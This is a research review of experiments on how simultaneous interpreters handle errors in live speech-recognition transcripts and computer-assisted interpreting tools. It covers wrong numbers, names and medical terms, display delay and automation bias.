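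A section full of numbers had the opposite effect. The trainees looked at the script more than in any other condition and switched to the video less. They may still have been listening to the spoken numbers, but this does mean that interpreters look mostly at the text in passages where a wrong digit would appear. One wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence is also much harder to notice than a speaker leaving the script.

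### The effect of display delay

With a live transcript, the interpreter must also wait for the text to appear. The time available to find an item, read it and compare it with the speech is at most

time to compare = ear–voice span − display delay.

The professional interpreters in the experiment by Yang and colleagues interpreted a word on average 3.5 to 5.3 seconds after hearing it. Tan and colleagues reported that their live transcript lagged two to three seconds behind the speaker. A lag that long would leave those professionals 0.5 to 3.3 seconds to read the transcript before speaking, and would leave no time for an interpreter who normally speaks after two seconds.

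Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, tested how long interpreters can wait for a number to appear on screen. Eight final-year master's students interpreted a seven-minute English speech into Italian. The researchers replaced each of the speech's 25 numbers with a beep, then showed the number alone on a screen. The delay was one second in the first part of the speech and increased by a second in each later part, up to five seconds.

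The students got 97–99% of the numbers right with delays of up to three seconds, 93% with four and 95% with five. Their fluency changed more, with stumbles over 6% of the numbers at three seconds and 26% at four. Their accuracy on what the numbers referred to fell from 100% at three seconds to 94% at four and 86% at five. Fantinuoli and Montecchio concluded that interpreters can manage a delay of two seconds without losing quality and three seconds without major disruption.

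Each of the eight students had about five numbers to interpret at each delay, so one wrong number changes the accuracy by roughly 2.5 percentage points, and the small drop in number accuracy could be chance. The rise in stumbling is too large to dismiss as chance, but tiredness may have contributed to it because the longest delays always came at the end of the speech. Professionals might also cope with longer delays than these students, who had not used such a tool before.

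The study's more important limitation for transcript errors is that a beep replaced the spoken numbers. The students had nothing to compare the screen with, so they could only copy it. The three-second limit therefore applies to using a displayed number, and checking one probably takes longer. A tool could meet that limit and still leave its users no time to compare the number with what they heard.

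A delay in the display probably affects copied errors in two opposite ways. Interpreters who speak before the text appears avoid copying its errors, unless they go back to "correct" themselves, but those who wait for the text may be less able to reject a wrong number. The net effect would depend on how many interpreters wait, which none of these experiments measured.

Interpreters sometimes go back and change what they have said. In Su and Li's experiment, the captions changed on screen about 5.8 times per 100 words, and the translated subtitles were less stable. One interpreter described having to revise their output when the subtitles changed the word order. In that case the software was making a correction, but a late error could prompt the same reaction.

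### How far scripts resemble live transcripts

A major advantage of planting mismatches in an experiment, rather than observing interpreters at work, is that researchers know exactly what the speaker said and what the screen showed at each point, so they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the mismatch. Chmiel and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that wrong text can mislead experienced professionals. Their results don't show how often interpreters would repeat errors from live speech recognition, because scripts and live transcripts differ in ways that could raise or lower that rate.

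A script is independent evidence of what the speaker wanted to say, so following it can be right even when the speaker says something else. A live transcript is generated from the same speech the interpreter hears, and an interpreter who heard a word clearly has little reason to prefer a transcript that differs. Interpreters who understand this may trust a transcript less than a script, but those who have mostly seen correct transcripts may not.

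Researchers can plant any number in a transcript, whereas a recogniser's errors usually sound similar to what the speaker said. An interpreter who vaguely remembers "fifteen" might reject "eighty" but accept "fifty", so planting numbers that sound quite different from the speech would make copying look rarer than it is. Live transcripts also contain obvious nonsense, which may make the interpreter warier for the rest of the speech.

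How the text appears also matters. Words in a live transcript arrive late, move and sometimes change, and the interpreter can usually also see the speaker. Robert, de Boe and Saxena (2025) point out in *Simultaneous interpreting (with text)* that the interpreters tested by Chmiel and colleagues saw only the text, although interpreters consider it crucial to see the speaker. The participants may therefore have read more than they would at work.

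Robert and colleagues gave 12 junior interpreters a paper transcript in a booth. The interpreters performed better with it than without it, but they all did the task with the transcript second, after some practice. Some looked at the transcript much more than others. An average reproduction rate could therefore hide the difference between interpreters who copy most errors and those who copy almost none.

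All these experiments concern simultaneous interpreting. A consecutive interpreter could ask the speaker to repeat a doubtful number.

Perhaps the most important difference is where the errors occur. In an experiment, researchers choose where to put errors in the text, including where the speech is clear. A recogniser is more likely to fail on rare names, unclear speech and noisy audio, which are hard for people too. Seeber and Amos note that listeners mishear rare words more often than common ones in noise. The transcript is therefore most likely to be wrong when the interpreter has heard least.

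## Wrong numbers

When the screen shows a wrong number, the interpreter has little to check it against, because the rest of the sentence rarely rules it out and the memory of the sound soon fades. *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) cites interpreting scholar Robin Setton's observation that errors typically occur when interpreters are more than three or four seconds behind the speaker. Interpreters cannot paraphrase a number they half remember, so they can only round it or leave it out.

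Digits on a screen, right or wrong, can also be easier to translate than spoken numbers. The French for 61 is "soixante-et-un" (sixty and one) and the Dutch is "eenenzestig" (one-and-sixty). An interpreter who hears the French has to reverse the order of the parts for a Dutch audience, but one who reads "61" can just say the Dutch word.

Interpreters can still notice a number that makes no sense. In *Can Computer-Assisted Interpreting (CAI) Tools Be Reliable Artificial Boothmates?*, Bereznaya (2022) tested a tool that displayed years with a dot, as in "2.019". The dot puzzled some interpreters at first, but none interpreted a year as a decimal.

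This check works less well when the interpreter does not know roughly how large the number should be. In a pilot study described in *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology* (Frittella, 2023), a speaker said that Madagascar had produced about 58,000 tons of nickel, and the screen showed "58.00.00". One interpreter said 58 million tons, although the world produced only about 2.5 million that year. Of the five interpreters, two gave an implausible amount, two attached the figure to the wrong thing and one summarised. The 58 million is an induced error, because the interpreter had to guess what the garbled display meant.

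Interpreters under pressure may give wrong numbers that common knowledge should rule out. Frittella (2019), in *70.6 Billion World Citizens*, studied number errors by Italian master's students. The figure in the title, presumably from one of the interpretations, is about nine times the world's population.

### A display that is always right

Desmet and colleagues measured how much a display helps when it makes no mistakes. Ten student interpreters at Ghent University, seven working from French and three from German, each interpreted four speeches into Dutch. Each speech contained 20 numbers. During the last two speeches, a screen in the room showed the three most recent numbers. The researchers had prepared slides with the numbers and moved to the next slide by hand, rather than with a speech recogniser, as soon as the speaker had finished saying a number.

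The students got 56.5% of the numbers right without the display and 86.5% with it.

| Type of number | Right without display | Right with display |
|---|---|---|
| Simple whole numbers, such as 60,000 | 70% | 85% |
| Complex whole numbers, such as 65,400 | 32% | 82% |
| Decimals | 51% | 90% |
| Years | 73% | 89% |

Practice may explain part of the gain, because the interpreters always worked without the display first. Slower speech does not explain any of it, since the speakers talked slightly faster in the speeches with the display.

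With the display, errors fell from 174 to 54, out of 400 numbers in each condition. Omissions fell from 106 to 39 and rounded numbers from 39 to 4. Errors of magnitude, such as 470 for 47, stayed about the same, at 3 without the display and 4 with it.

The screen showed the correct number every time, so none of the 54 remaining errors can have been copied from a wrong number. When an interpreter using a live tool says a wrong number, the mistake may also be the interpreter's own. Researchers can only tell by comparing the interpretation with what the screen showed at that moment.

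The drop in rounding would be less welcome if the display could show wrong numbers. An interpreter who says "about eleven million" does little harm if the later digits on the screen are wrong, but one who reads out every digit repeats the whole error. Desmet and colleagues describe their result as the upper limit for such tools and call for tests of what interpreters do when the number on the screen differs from what the speaker said.

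### Tests with live speech recognition

Defrancq and Fantinuoli, in *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, replaced the simulated display with a real recogniser. First-time users saw a running transcript with the numbers highlighted, and 96% of the numbers on the screen were right. According to Defrancq and Snoeck's slides, *The Artificial Boothmate (ABM)*, the recogniser picked up 99% of the spoken numbers and displayed them about 0.7 seconds after the speaker finished saying them. The slides plot voice pitch for only six interpreters from the 2019 experiments, so the sample was probably very small.

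Russello and Carbutto (2023) report in *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students* that the transcript reduced the error rate in Defrancq and Fantinuoli's experiment from 32.3% to 9.8%. Only about four numbers per 100 were wrong on the screen, so at most about four of the roughly ten remaining errors per 100 could have been copied from it. The real figure is probably lower, since the interpreters consulted the transcript for just over half of the numbers. If they looked at wrong numbers as often as at right ones, they read about two wrong numbers per 100. Defrancq and Fantinuoli still found some evidence of overreliance on the transcript, but their experiment had too few wrong numbers to show much about how often interpreters copy them.

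In a similar 2021 experiment by Pisani and Fantinuoli, the interpreters' error rate fell from 39.8% without support to 14.8% with it. Bereznaya gives the precision of their recogniser as 81.43%, so nearly one displayed number in five was wrong. If the tool displayed almost all the numbers, the interpreters must have got some of the wrongly displayed ones right, because they made fewer errors than the tool. Bereznaya similarly concludes that they used the display to support their own skills, not to replace them.

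Professionals gained much less from such a tool. Defrancq and Snoeck report a 2020 test with 22 interpreters at the European Commission, half working into Spanish and half into Dutch. The share of complete renditions rose by 3.1% in one group and 5.8% in the other. When asked whether they had noticed the tool making mistakes, 5% of respondents said often, 63% sometimes, 16% rarely and 16% never. The questions covered terms as well as numbers. Interpreters who answered "never" may have missed mistakes, so the answers do not show how many wrong numbers reached the interpreters' output.

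Frittella's pilot tested a prototype of SmarTerp, a tool that displays numbers, names, acronyms and terms to interpreters. The tool displayed five items wrongly to each of the five interpreters, which makes 25 cases. The interpretation contained an error in 12 of these (48%), left the item out in one, had a minor problem in another and was correct in the other 11. When the display was right, interpreters made errors in only 15 of 185 cases (8%). These figures mix numbers with names and terms, and an interpreter's error counted whether or not it matched what was on the screen.

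### Individual errors in four interpretations

In Bereznaya's thesis, four professional interpreters with 15 to 35 years' experience interpreted a speech of about five minutes from English into Russian. Bereznaya had adapted the speech from a Siemens presentation of annual results and added more numbers. The interpreters could see a test version of InterpretBank, a computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) tool, which displayed only numbers and their units. The thesis lists faults in this display and prints all the interpretations, so readers can follow single numbers from the speaker to the listener.

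The speech contained 36 numbers, or 144 across the four sessions. The tool missed or wrongly displayed 16 of these. The interpreters made 43 errors, 28 of them omissions, and Bereznaya attributes six of the 43 to a wrong or missing display.

The clearest case is a sentence in which the speaker gave earnings per share as "one euro and forty-five cents". The recogniser transcribed "euro" as "year", and the display then changed several times. Bereznaya labels the interpreters P1 to P4.

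| Interpreter | Successive displays | Interpretation, in English | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1_year, 45, 5 | Nothing about earnings per share | Omission |
| P2 | 1_year, 5, 0.45 | "a euro 45 cents" | Correct |
| P3 | 1_year, 45, 4, 0.45 | "for one year", "0.45 cents" | Reproduced error |
| P4 | 1_year, 40, 45, 0.45 | "rose by 0.45%" | Reproduced figure, wrong unit |

Bereznaya's error table gives P3's version as "45 cents", but the printed interpretation contains "one year" and "0.45", which both match the screen. P3 might have misheard "euro" as "year", which was also the recogniser's error, but is unlikely to have heard "0.45". P4 took only the figure from the screen. The percentage may come from the sentences just before, which were full of percentages.

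In the interview afterwards, P2 recalled that the speaker had said something like 1.5 and that the screen had shown "like 0.45 or something", which "clashed with what I heard". P2 had interpreted the number correctly a few minutes earlier but by then no longer remembered it.

Two other errors came from the tool's layout. It displayed 150,000 and 300,000 with the first three digits highlighted on top and the last three zeros underneath. P1 and P4 read only the top line both times. They told their listeners that 150 people used the company's learning platform and that the company had 300 colleagues around the world. Both had just been talking about billions in orders or revenue, so a staff of 300 should have seemed far too small. P2 and P3 got both numbers right. The recogniser had transcribed the numbers correctly, so an error rate for the transcript would not include these mistakes.

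Altogether, the interpreters saw a wrong or misleading version of these three amounts 12 times and followed it six times. P4 followed it three times, P1 twice, P3 once and P2 never. Afterwards, P4 reported using practically all the numbers on the screen, and P2 at least half. Three amounts and four people are too few for a general estimate, and the differences between the interpreters are as notable as the average rate of one in two.

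Other recognition errors did not affect the interpreters' output. In some sessions "123%" appeared correctly for about three seconds, then changed to "120" and finally to "3%". All four interpreters said 123%, perhaps because they had read the first version. The tool also sometimes misrecognized "success" as "six" and briefly displayed a 6. No interpreter said "six", probably because the sentence gave them no reason to expect a number.

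The interpreters also misheard things themselves. P2, the most accurate of the four, mistook "the sharp increase in net income" for the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment returns, and missed the figure of 6.7 billion euros that followed. P2 also began to say 60% instead of 16% but corrected it at once. The screen may have prompted the correction, but the thesis does not establish this. Bereznaya had no comparison condition without the tool, so her results show how individual errors arose but not whether the tool caused more errors than it prevented.

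### A tool compared with a boothmate

Conference interpreters usually work in pairs, and the one who is not speaking often writes down numbers for the other. Desmet and colleagues cite an error rate of about 18% for numbers in recordings from the European Parliament, compared with 40–50% in most experiments, where interpreters work alone. They say a partner's help could explain the difference, but that this can't be verified.

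Russello and Carbutto compared help from a fellow student with help from InterpretBank. Sixteen students in Rome interpreted a nine-minute English speech with 64 numbers into Italian. Eight had a fellow student beside them who wrote down the numbers, and eight watched a recording of InterpretBank's live output. The tool displayed 56 of the 64 numbers, 51 of them completely right. Numbers appeared after 4.2 seconds on average, and one took almost 19.

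Russello and Carbutto report error rates of 55.6% with a boothmate and 50% with the tool, but their error counts give rates of 49% and 50%. Interpreters made 249 errors with a boothmate and 257 with the tool, out of 512 numbers in each group. The two kinds of help were therefore about equally good, and neither prevented a high error rate.

Students with the tool made 16 errors of magnitude, almost always where the software's transcription was wrong or incomplete, while students with a boothmate made 10. When the tool displayed "11.274 million" as "11.2 174 million", one student said 174 million. Others rounded the number to "11 million". They also rounded 1.931 million, which the tool displayed as "1.9 130 1 million", to "almost two million". Students with a boothmate often left such numbers out, possibly because the boothmate had not managed to write them down.

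A garbled number can be better than none if the interpreter recognises the problem and rounds the number. A boothmate who misses a number can leave a gap, which the interpreter will notice, whereas a recogniser may display a wrong number that looks just like a correct one. But boothmates also mishear numbers and write them down wrongly. Russello and Carbutto did not collect the boothmates' notes, so their study cannot show how many wrong numbers the boothmates wrote down, or whether students copied these more or less often than the tool's mistakes.

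Interpreters may also trust the tool more than a human boothmate, as three of the five interpreters in Frittella's pilot said they would. One said that a computer seems infallible, while a colleague may respond to a request for help with a blank stare. The same interpreter admitted that they had stopped listening to the numbers and expected the tool to do the work.

### Right digits, wrong meaning

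Frittella criticises most studies of these tools for checking only whether the interpreter said the right numeral, and ignoring what it refers to and its unit of measurement. The error counts by Desmet and colleagues, by Defrancq and Fantinuoli, and by Pisani and Fantinuoli all have this limitation. An interpreter could attach half the numbers to the wrong things and still score 100% by reading every numeral correctly from the screen.

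A display can encourage this kind of error by drawing attention to the numeral and away from the words around it. Two of the ten students tested by Desmet and colleagues said the display sometimes made them focus on numbers at the expense of other content. In Frittella's pilot, the speaker said Namibia's diamond production amounted to 2.52 million carats. The screen did not show the words "diamond production", and two of the five interpreters left them out. One said only that Namibia had produced 2.52 million carats. Listeners could probably work out from "carats" that this meant diamonds, but few units show so clearly what is being measured.

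In the pilot, the interpreters got 80% of isolated numerals right, but only 48% of complete numerical statements, which also required the details around the figure to be correct. The tool made some mistakes in the harder task, so lost context explains only part of the gap.

The interpretations printed by Bereznaya contain several cases in which the digits are right and the statement is wrong:

- The speaker said that the company had raised its outlook four times during the year. The tool did not display the "four", and Bereznaya counts three of the four interpreters as having interpreted it correctly. But the Russian wording of two of them means "fourfold", so their listeners heard about one enormous increase or success instead of four upward revisions.
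- Revenue had grown by 17% in Germany, 9% in the United States and 12% in China. P1 gave all three percentages correctly but in the future tense, after introducing the passage as being about goals. Results that the company had already achieved became targets.
- P3 gave net income as 6.7 billion dollars, and P4 gave orders as 19.1 billion dollars. Both amounts were in euros, but the error tables list neither as a mistake.

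Interpreters could make all of these errors with a correct display or without a tool, so a correct number on the screen does not guarantee a correct statement. These errors also mean that the 43 errors in the thesis are an undercount. A similar loss of direction would be serious in many other settings. For example, reducing a dose to 5 milligrams and reducing it by 5 milligrams would look the same on a display of numbers and units.

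Scoring only the numeral can hide a speech recognition error that an interpreter repeats. In the pilot by Tan and colleagues, a trainee copied "60 minutes" for 60 mg, and this scoring would count that as correct.

Developers could display more of the context. Russello and Carbutto describe a 2023 experiment by Brunetti, who compared InterpretBank's display with a mock-up that also showed what each number referred to. The mock-up raised accuracy by 28.5% from English into Italian and by 28% in the other direction. Part of the gain may come from the mock-up having no delay or recognition errors. With live recognition, the added words can be wrong too. "1_year" looked like a number with its context, and P3 included both parts in the interpretation.

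## Wrong names and specialised terms

One interpreter in Frittella's pilot study pointed out that interpreters can round a number they are unsure of but cannot approximate a name. Recognition errors affect specialised terms differently from names, because an interpreter who understands the subject can explain a term instead of translating it.

### Repeating, reading or omitting a name

Suppose a doctor refers a patient to a "Dr Jensen", whom the interpreter has never heard of, and the transcript shows "Dr Johnson". The interpreter can repeat the name as they heard it, read out the name on the screen, or say "a colleague" instead.

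To repeat a name by sound, the interpreter has to remember syllables that mean nothing to them while still saying something else. Reading the name takes less memory, but the interpreter must work out the pronunciation from the spelling. Leaving the name out is harmless if the listener already knows who is meant, but not if a patient has to ask for Dr Jensen at reception.

A misspelt name does no harm in interpreting if it still sounds right when spoken. The serious errors replace one real name with another, such as "Jensen" with "Johnson", because an interpreter who didn't catch the spoken name has no reason to doubt the one in the transcript.

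Interpreters can also say a wrong name when the tool spells it correctly. In the main study of SmarTerp, Frittella asked ten practising conference interpreters to interpret an English speech about African economies into Italian. They had taken an online course on the tool and practised with it. SmarTerp showed names, numbers and terms in separate columns, two seconds after the speaker said them. The developers had corrected the prototype after the pilot, and it displayed everything as intended except for one missing number.

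The speech contained seven names, and the ten interpreters mispronounced them in 30 of 70 cases (43%). Nine mispronounced "Soraya Hakuziyaremye", but nobody had trouble with "Victor Harison". Some stopped, leaned forward and squinted at the screen to read a long name, and then missed what came next. One who read out "Hazuziariame" left out the name of the ministry that followed. The speaker had just said each name, so these interpreters were probably reading instead of repeating the sound, although some may have tried to repeat it and failed.

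Interpreters also missed words next to the names. The speaker introduced "Ms Giovanie Biha", but four of the ten interpreters referred to her as a man. SmarTerp did not display job titles, and interpreters often left these out or got them wrong. In the pilot, one interpreter called Biha, a deputy executive secretary at the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, "Vice-Minister for Trade and Industry", using the ministry of the person named just before her. Listeners get no sign of a mistake when a correct name is given with the wrong job, just as when a correct number is attached to the wrong thing.

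Scores for names depend heavily on whether pronunciation counts. Frittella deducted only 5% for a mispronounced name, so the interpreters averaged 90% on a sentence containing a single name, even though eight of them mispronounced it. This small deduction is reasonable when the audience can still tell who is meant, but it would be too lenient for a drug name that the patient has to repeat to a pharmacist.

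### Where trainees look when a name appears

Yuan and Wang (2023), in *Cognitive processing of the extra visual layer of live captioning*, tracked the eye movements of 13 trainees as they interpreted an English speech into Chinese on Zoom, with live captions for half of the speech. In passages with numbers and names, the trainees' error rate was 23.2% with captions and 53.6% without. The two conditions used different halves of the speech, but the researchers had matched the passages for difficulty and speed, so differences between the halves are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

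Zoom's captions contained mistakes, but every number and name was correct. The interpreters' remaining errors therefore can't have been copied from a wrong number or name in the captions. Yuan and Wang did not score names separately from numbers, so the benefit of the captions for names alone is unknown.

The eye-tracking results are more relevant to wrong names. In passages with numbers and names, the trainees spent 76% of the time looking at the captions and 21% looking at the speaker's face. Around the time a number or name appeared, they looked almost only at the captions. If Zoom had written "Johnson" for "Jensen", most of them would have seen it, but the experiment could not show how many would then have said "Johnson".

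### How a misheard term becomes a wrong translation

A tool with a glossary also has to match terms and show their translations, a step mostly unnecessary for names and numbers. Suppose a doctor says "hypotension" (low blood pressure) and the interpreter's English–German glossary contains both this word and "hypertension" (high blood pressure).

| Text from the recogniser | Translation on the display | Effect |
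|---|---|---|
| hypotension | niedriger Blutdruck (low blood pressure) | Correct help |
| high potential | None | The interpreter has to manage alone |
| hypertension | hoher Blutdruck (high blood pressure) | A correct translation of the wrong term |

The last case is the most dangerous. An interpreter who sees "hypertension" can compare it with the similar-sounding word the doctor said and might notice the mismatch. An interpreter who sees only "hoher Blutdruck" cannot make this comparison, because the German translations sound different from both English words. The suggestion also looks reliable because it comes from the interpreter's own glossary, like the "wave energy" that Fantinuoli's prototype showed for "save energy".

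Interpreters disagree about whether a tool should show both languages. Some who tested SmarTerp felt that seeing the original term made the translation more trustworthy. Others considered it clutter because they had no time to compare the two. A display with only translations is quicker to read but removes the easiest way to notice a misrecognised term.

Interpreters can also use their subject knowledge to catch errors. If the patient has been fainting on standing up, a medical interpreter would expect low blood pressure and might question "hoher Blutdruck". But interpreters may know least about the terms they most need help with. One pilot participant said they already knew the terms in their glossary and would consult the tool only for a term they had never heard. They could then "only trust" the suggestion, because they could not judge whether it was right.

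Timing makes this check even harder. An interpreter in the main study described reading a suggested term aloud while still judging whether it was plausible. By the time they had doubts, they had already said the term and had no time to add a better one.

Interpreters who check the tool's output can also reject a correct translation. The speaker in Frittella's main study put Africa's gross domestic product at 3.42 trillion dollars, and SmarTerp displayed "trillion" in Italian as "bilione". The word is correct, but Italians rarely use it, and it looks like the English "billion". Six of the ten interpreters said "miliardo", which means a billion, so their figure was a thousand times too small. Two of the six had first said the right word and then changed it. One was still puzzled afterwards about how the tool could have got it wrong.

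### How interpreters use displayed terms

Interpreters often ignore large parts of a running transcript, but they may look at nearly everything in a display that contains only terms. In *Computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Prandi (2023) tested nine interpreting students in Germany with three English speeches about energy, each containing 36 specialised terms. The students interpreted one speech with a PDF glossary, one with InterpretBank, where they had to type in each term, and one with simulated speech recognition, for which Prandi had prepared slides that showed each term and its German translation about a second after the speaker said it. All nine students looked at every term on the slides.

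The conditions made this easy, because the speaker talked slowly, at about 104 words a minute, and paused for five seconds after every few sentences. Prandi had also removed all names and numbers so that they would not distract from the terms. Still, interpreters would probably read a wrong translation in such a display, whereas many errors in a full transcript go unread.

Prandi's scoring would suit a study of wrong translations because it covered the term as well as serious errors and complete omissions in the sentence containing it and in the next sentence, where the effects of a distraction may appear. But the simulated display always showed the right term, so the students had no wrong translations to copy. Showing a few wrong translations would make the same design a direct test of copying.

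Interpreters can get a statement wrong even when the correct terms are on the screen. In Frittella's main study, interpreters averaged 99% on a list of three unfamiliar terms but 45% on three terms in a sentence with a complicated argument. SmarTerp displayed the terms correctly in both cases. For the complicated sentence, two interpreters gave all the content, two gave part of it, four gave only a general statement and two said something wrong or meaningless. Checking only whether the terms were present would have missed many of these problems.

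### Misrecognised terms in a live transcript

In the master's thesis *Computer-assisted interpreting and automatic speech recognition*, Szilas (2023) traced individual recognition errors. Four advanced interpreting students and two recent graduates interpreted a ten-minute speech from the European Parliament from English into German. Each used CASSIS, a tool with a running transcript and a column of translations, for one half of the speech and a spreadsheet glossary for the other, so three interpreters had the tool for each term and three did not. The transcript had a word error rate of about 7.4%. All its numbers were correct, but several terms were wrong.

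| Spoken term | Transcript | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE, an EU scheme that supported workers | "a stupid show Vista Portage" | All three left it out | One included it, two left it out |
| EU Digital Certificate | "you did it so certificate" | One gave the full term, two said only "certificate" | Two gave the full meaning, one explained it |
| European tech sovereignty | "European text sovereignty" | None got it right | None got it right |

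In these cases, the interpreters mostly lost the term or part of it, and none copied the wrong words from the transcript. In another case, the transcript showed "European house union" for "European Health Union". An interpreter tried to work out what this meant, paused for about three seconds and used the German word for "result" instead. This looks like an induced error, since the interpreter reported that the misspelt word had set them thinking.

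One probable reason for the lack of copying is that copying the errors would have meant translating nonsense. Interpreters can translate "fifty" directly into German, but "house union" is not in the glossary and has no obvious German equivalent. They have to stop and think, which makes the error easier to notice but takes time.

The tool does not fully explain the errors in interpreting "tech sovereignty". One interpreter who was waiting for a translation on the screen heard "tax sovereignty" and spoke of European tax independence. The interpreter did not copy this from the recogniser, which had written "text". Two of the three interpreters without the tool also misunderstood the term, possibly because of the speaker's accent.

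The comparison for the digital certificate suggests that the faulty transcript did some damage, because the interpreters without it managed to express the meaning. But a difference of two people in groups of three could easily be due to chance. Szilas suspects that interpreters who expect help from the screen use other techniques less, such as paraphrasing or working out a term from the context.

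Over the whole speech, term accuracy was on average 7 percentage points higher with CASSIS. Four of the six interpreters improved by 6 to 20 points. The other two did about 5 points worse, and they had looked for terms mainly in the running transcript, where CASSIS highlighted them in English, rather than in the column of translations. With so few people, the link may be a coincidence, but it fits the reports of three interpreters who began by reading the transcript and lost trust in it after seeing mistakes.

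Interpreters' memories of what the tool showed are not always reliable. One recalled waiting for a German translation of "single market" that never appeared, but the screen recording showed that it had appeared about a second after the speaker used the term. Studies that rely on interviews alone could therefore report that the tool failed to show a term when it had shown it, or miss errors that the interpreter never noticed.

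### Medical talks with a live tool

In *The Use of ASR-CAI Tools and their Impact on Interpreters' Performance*, Tammasrisawat and Rangponsumrit (2023) had four trainees in Bangkok interpret two ten-minute medical talks from English into Thai, one on fertility treatment and one on endometriosis. The talks contained 61 and 56 specialised terms respectively and ran at a brisk 160 words a minute. The trainees used InterpretBank with live speech recognition for the first talk and only a glossary document for the second.

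InterpretBank correctly transcribed and identified 80% of the glossary terms. But half of the segments in the transcript contained an error that could change the meaning or make it unclear, so the text around a correct term was often unreliable.

The trainees still did better with the tool. They mistranslated 48% fewer terms and left 72% fewer in English. Practice cannot explain this, because the session with the tool always came first. But each talk appeared in only one condition, so the second talk may have been harder to interpret. The trainees may also have been tired by then.

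At one point, the speaker said "IVF can be performed for a number of different reasons", and the transcript began "I have to be performed". Tammasrisawat and Rangponsumrit report that this nonsensical text confused the trainees and led to errors. Trainees who relied on the transcript said they struggled to correct themselves quickly when the text was wrong. The researchers attribute some mistranslations to this but do not count how many repeated the wrong text.

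Correct suggestions caused trouble when there were too many. In one passage, the screen showed eight terms and their translations at once, and most trainees had difficulty finding the ones they needed. Du and Muñoz (2024), in *New approaches to study the cognitive impact of a CAI tool*, also found that interpreters struggled to search for information in dense speech, although InterpretBank seemed to improve their precision with terms. Some of the Bangkok trainees apparently used the displayed terms as clues to sentences they had missed. They then said the right terms but added or changed information around them. If speech recognition had got one of those terms wrong, they could have built a whole false sentence on it.

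### When the tool shows nothing

A missing term can matter as much as a wrong one. In Frittella's pilot, the speaker said that the soil was rich in the rare metals "praseodymium, dysprosium, and terbium". SmarTerp displayed only praseodymium and terbium, and all five interpreters said those two and left out dysprosium. The tool missed three items in the speech, and the interpreters left them out in 14 of 15 cases (93%). Some would probably have missed dysprosium without a tool too, but relying on the screen may have made the omission more likely.

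In the Bangkok study, InterpretBank did not show a translation for "male factor infertility". Two of the four trainees paused for several seconds and left the term out. The delay also made them lose information from the following sentences.

Real assignments probably produce more of these gaps. Szilas and the Bangkok researchers built their glossaries from the speeches themselves, so every specialised term was in them. An interpreter preparing for a real meeting has to guess which terms will come up.

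Developers can make the tool stricter about what it displays, so that it shows fewer wrong items but misses more. Fantinuoli has recommended strictness. In Frittella's pilot, which allows a rough check of this advice, interpreters made serious errors in 12 of 25 cases when the display was wrong and omissions in 14 of 15 when it was empty.

If each serious error counts as critical on the NTR scale (1 point) and each omission as major (0.5 points), the average deduction is about 0.5 points for a wrong item and 0.47 for a missing one, so the two failures are about equally bad. If omissions count only as minor (0.25 points), the average deduction for a missing item falls to 0.23, and being strict about which items to display is clearly better. These averages come from eight displayed or missing items and five interpreters, which is enough to illustrate the trade-off but not to settle it.

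User complaints may be misleading here. The pilot participants tended to blame themselves when they left out something the tool had missed, but blamed the tool when it showed something wrong. Developers who rely on feedback would then hear too little about missing terms.

### Numbers, names and terms compared

In the 2026 tests, recognisers mostly had lower error rates on numbers than on names and medical terms, at least in clear speech. The interpreting experiments fit this pattern. Szilas found a transcript with every number right but several terms wrong, and InterpretBank missed or misrecognised a fifth of the terms in the Bangkok talks. How names compare is less certain, because familiar names are much easier to recognise than rare ones, and Zoom got every name right in Yuan and Wang's study.

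No study appears to rank the three error types by how often interpreters reproduce them when working with live speech recognition. Chmiel and colleagues reported accuracy scores for planted errors, but neither those scores nor the figures from Frittella's pilot show how often interpreters copied each type. Any ranking is therefore an inference from how interpreters handle each kind of item.

| Wrong item on the screen | What makes copying easy | What could prevent it |
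|---|---|---|
| Number | It is short, plausible and easy to translate | A clear memory of the sound, or a sense of the right size |
| Unfamiliar name | The interpreter can read it without understanding it | A clear memory of the sound |
| Wrong term with a translation | The translation is ready to say and looks reliable | Subject knowledge, or the original term beside the translation |
| Garbled term without a translation | Little, since the interpreter must first make sense of it | The nonsense is usually visible |

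On this reasoning, interpreters would copy wrong numbers and ready-made wrong translations most often, and garbled terms least often. Unfamiliar names probably fall in between, because a difficult spelling makes some interpreters hesitate or give up. Garbled terms would mostly cause omissions and induced errors, as in the cases Szilas traced.

A type of item with a high reproduction rate may not be the main source of copied errors, because it may rarely be wrong on the screen. If 5% of numbers are wrong on the screen and interpreters copy 60% of those, 3 in every 100 numbers reach the listener as copied errors. The rate is the same for terms if 20% are wrong and interpreters copy only 15% of those. The totals also depend on the speech, since a financial report contains far more numbers than names, and the reverse is true of a conference opening.

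The harm from a recognition error depends on what the error changes and whether the listener can notice it. A wrong number usually produces a false but believable statement that few listeners can detect. Engineers at a technical meeting may recognise a wrong term and work out the right one, but a patient who hears "high blood pressure" instead of "low" probably cannot. Most misspelt names are harmless when spoken, but a name that belongs to someone else can send a patient to the wrong doctor. Drug names may be the most dangerous, because an interpreter can read one out without knowing what the drug does, and the wrong name may belong to another real drug.

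## When interpreters rely most on the transcript

Interpreters are more likely to read out a wrong dose or drug name when fast speech, an unfamiliar accent or a long delay makes the speaker's words harder to hear or remember, because the transcript is then the easier source. Several researchers have measured how much interpreters use the text in such conditions. Most used accurate transcripts, so they learned more about how much interpreters rely on the text than about how often interpreters copy its errors.

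### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists have studied over-reliance on machines since the 1990s, often with aircraft cockpits in mind. Besides automation bias, they describe complacency, which means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The others had only the instruments, which were always right. The computer was highly reliable but sometimes failed, and its failures led to two kinds of error:

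- An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. When the computer gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.
- An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not report it. When the computer failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer.

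Interpreters make errors of both commission and omission. An interpreter who hears "fifteen" but says "fifty" because the screen shows it makes an error of commission. Leaving out "dysprosium" because SmarTerp did not display it, as happened in Frittella's pilot, is probably an error of omission.

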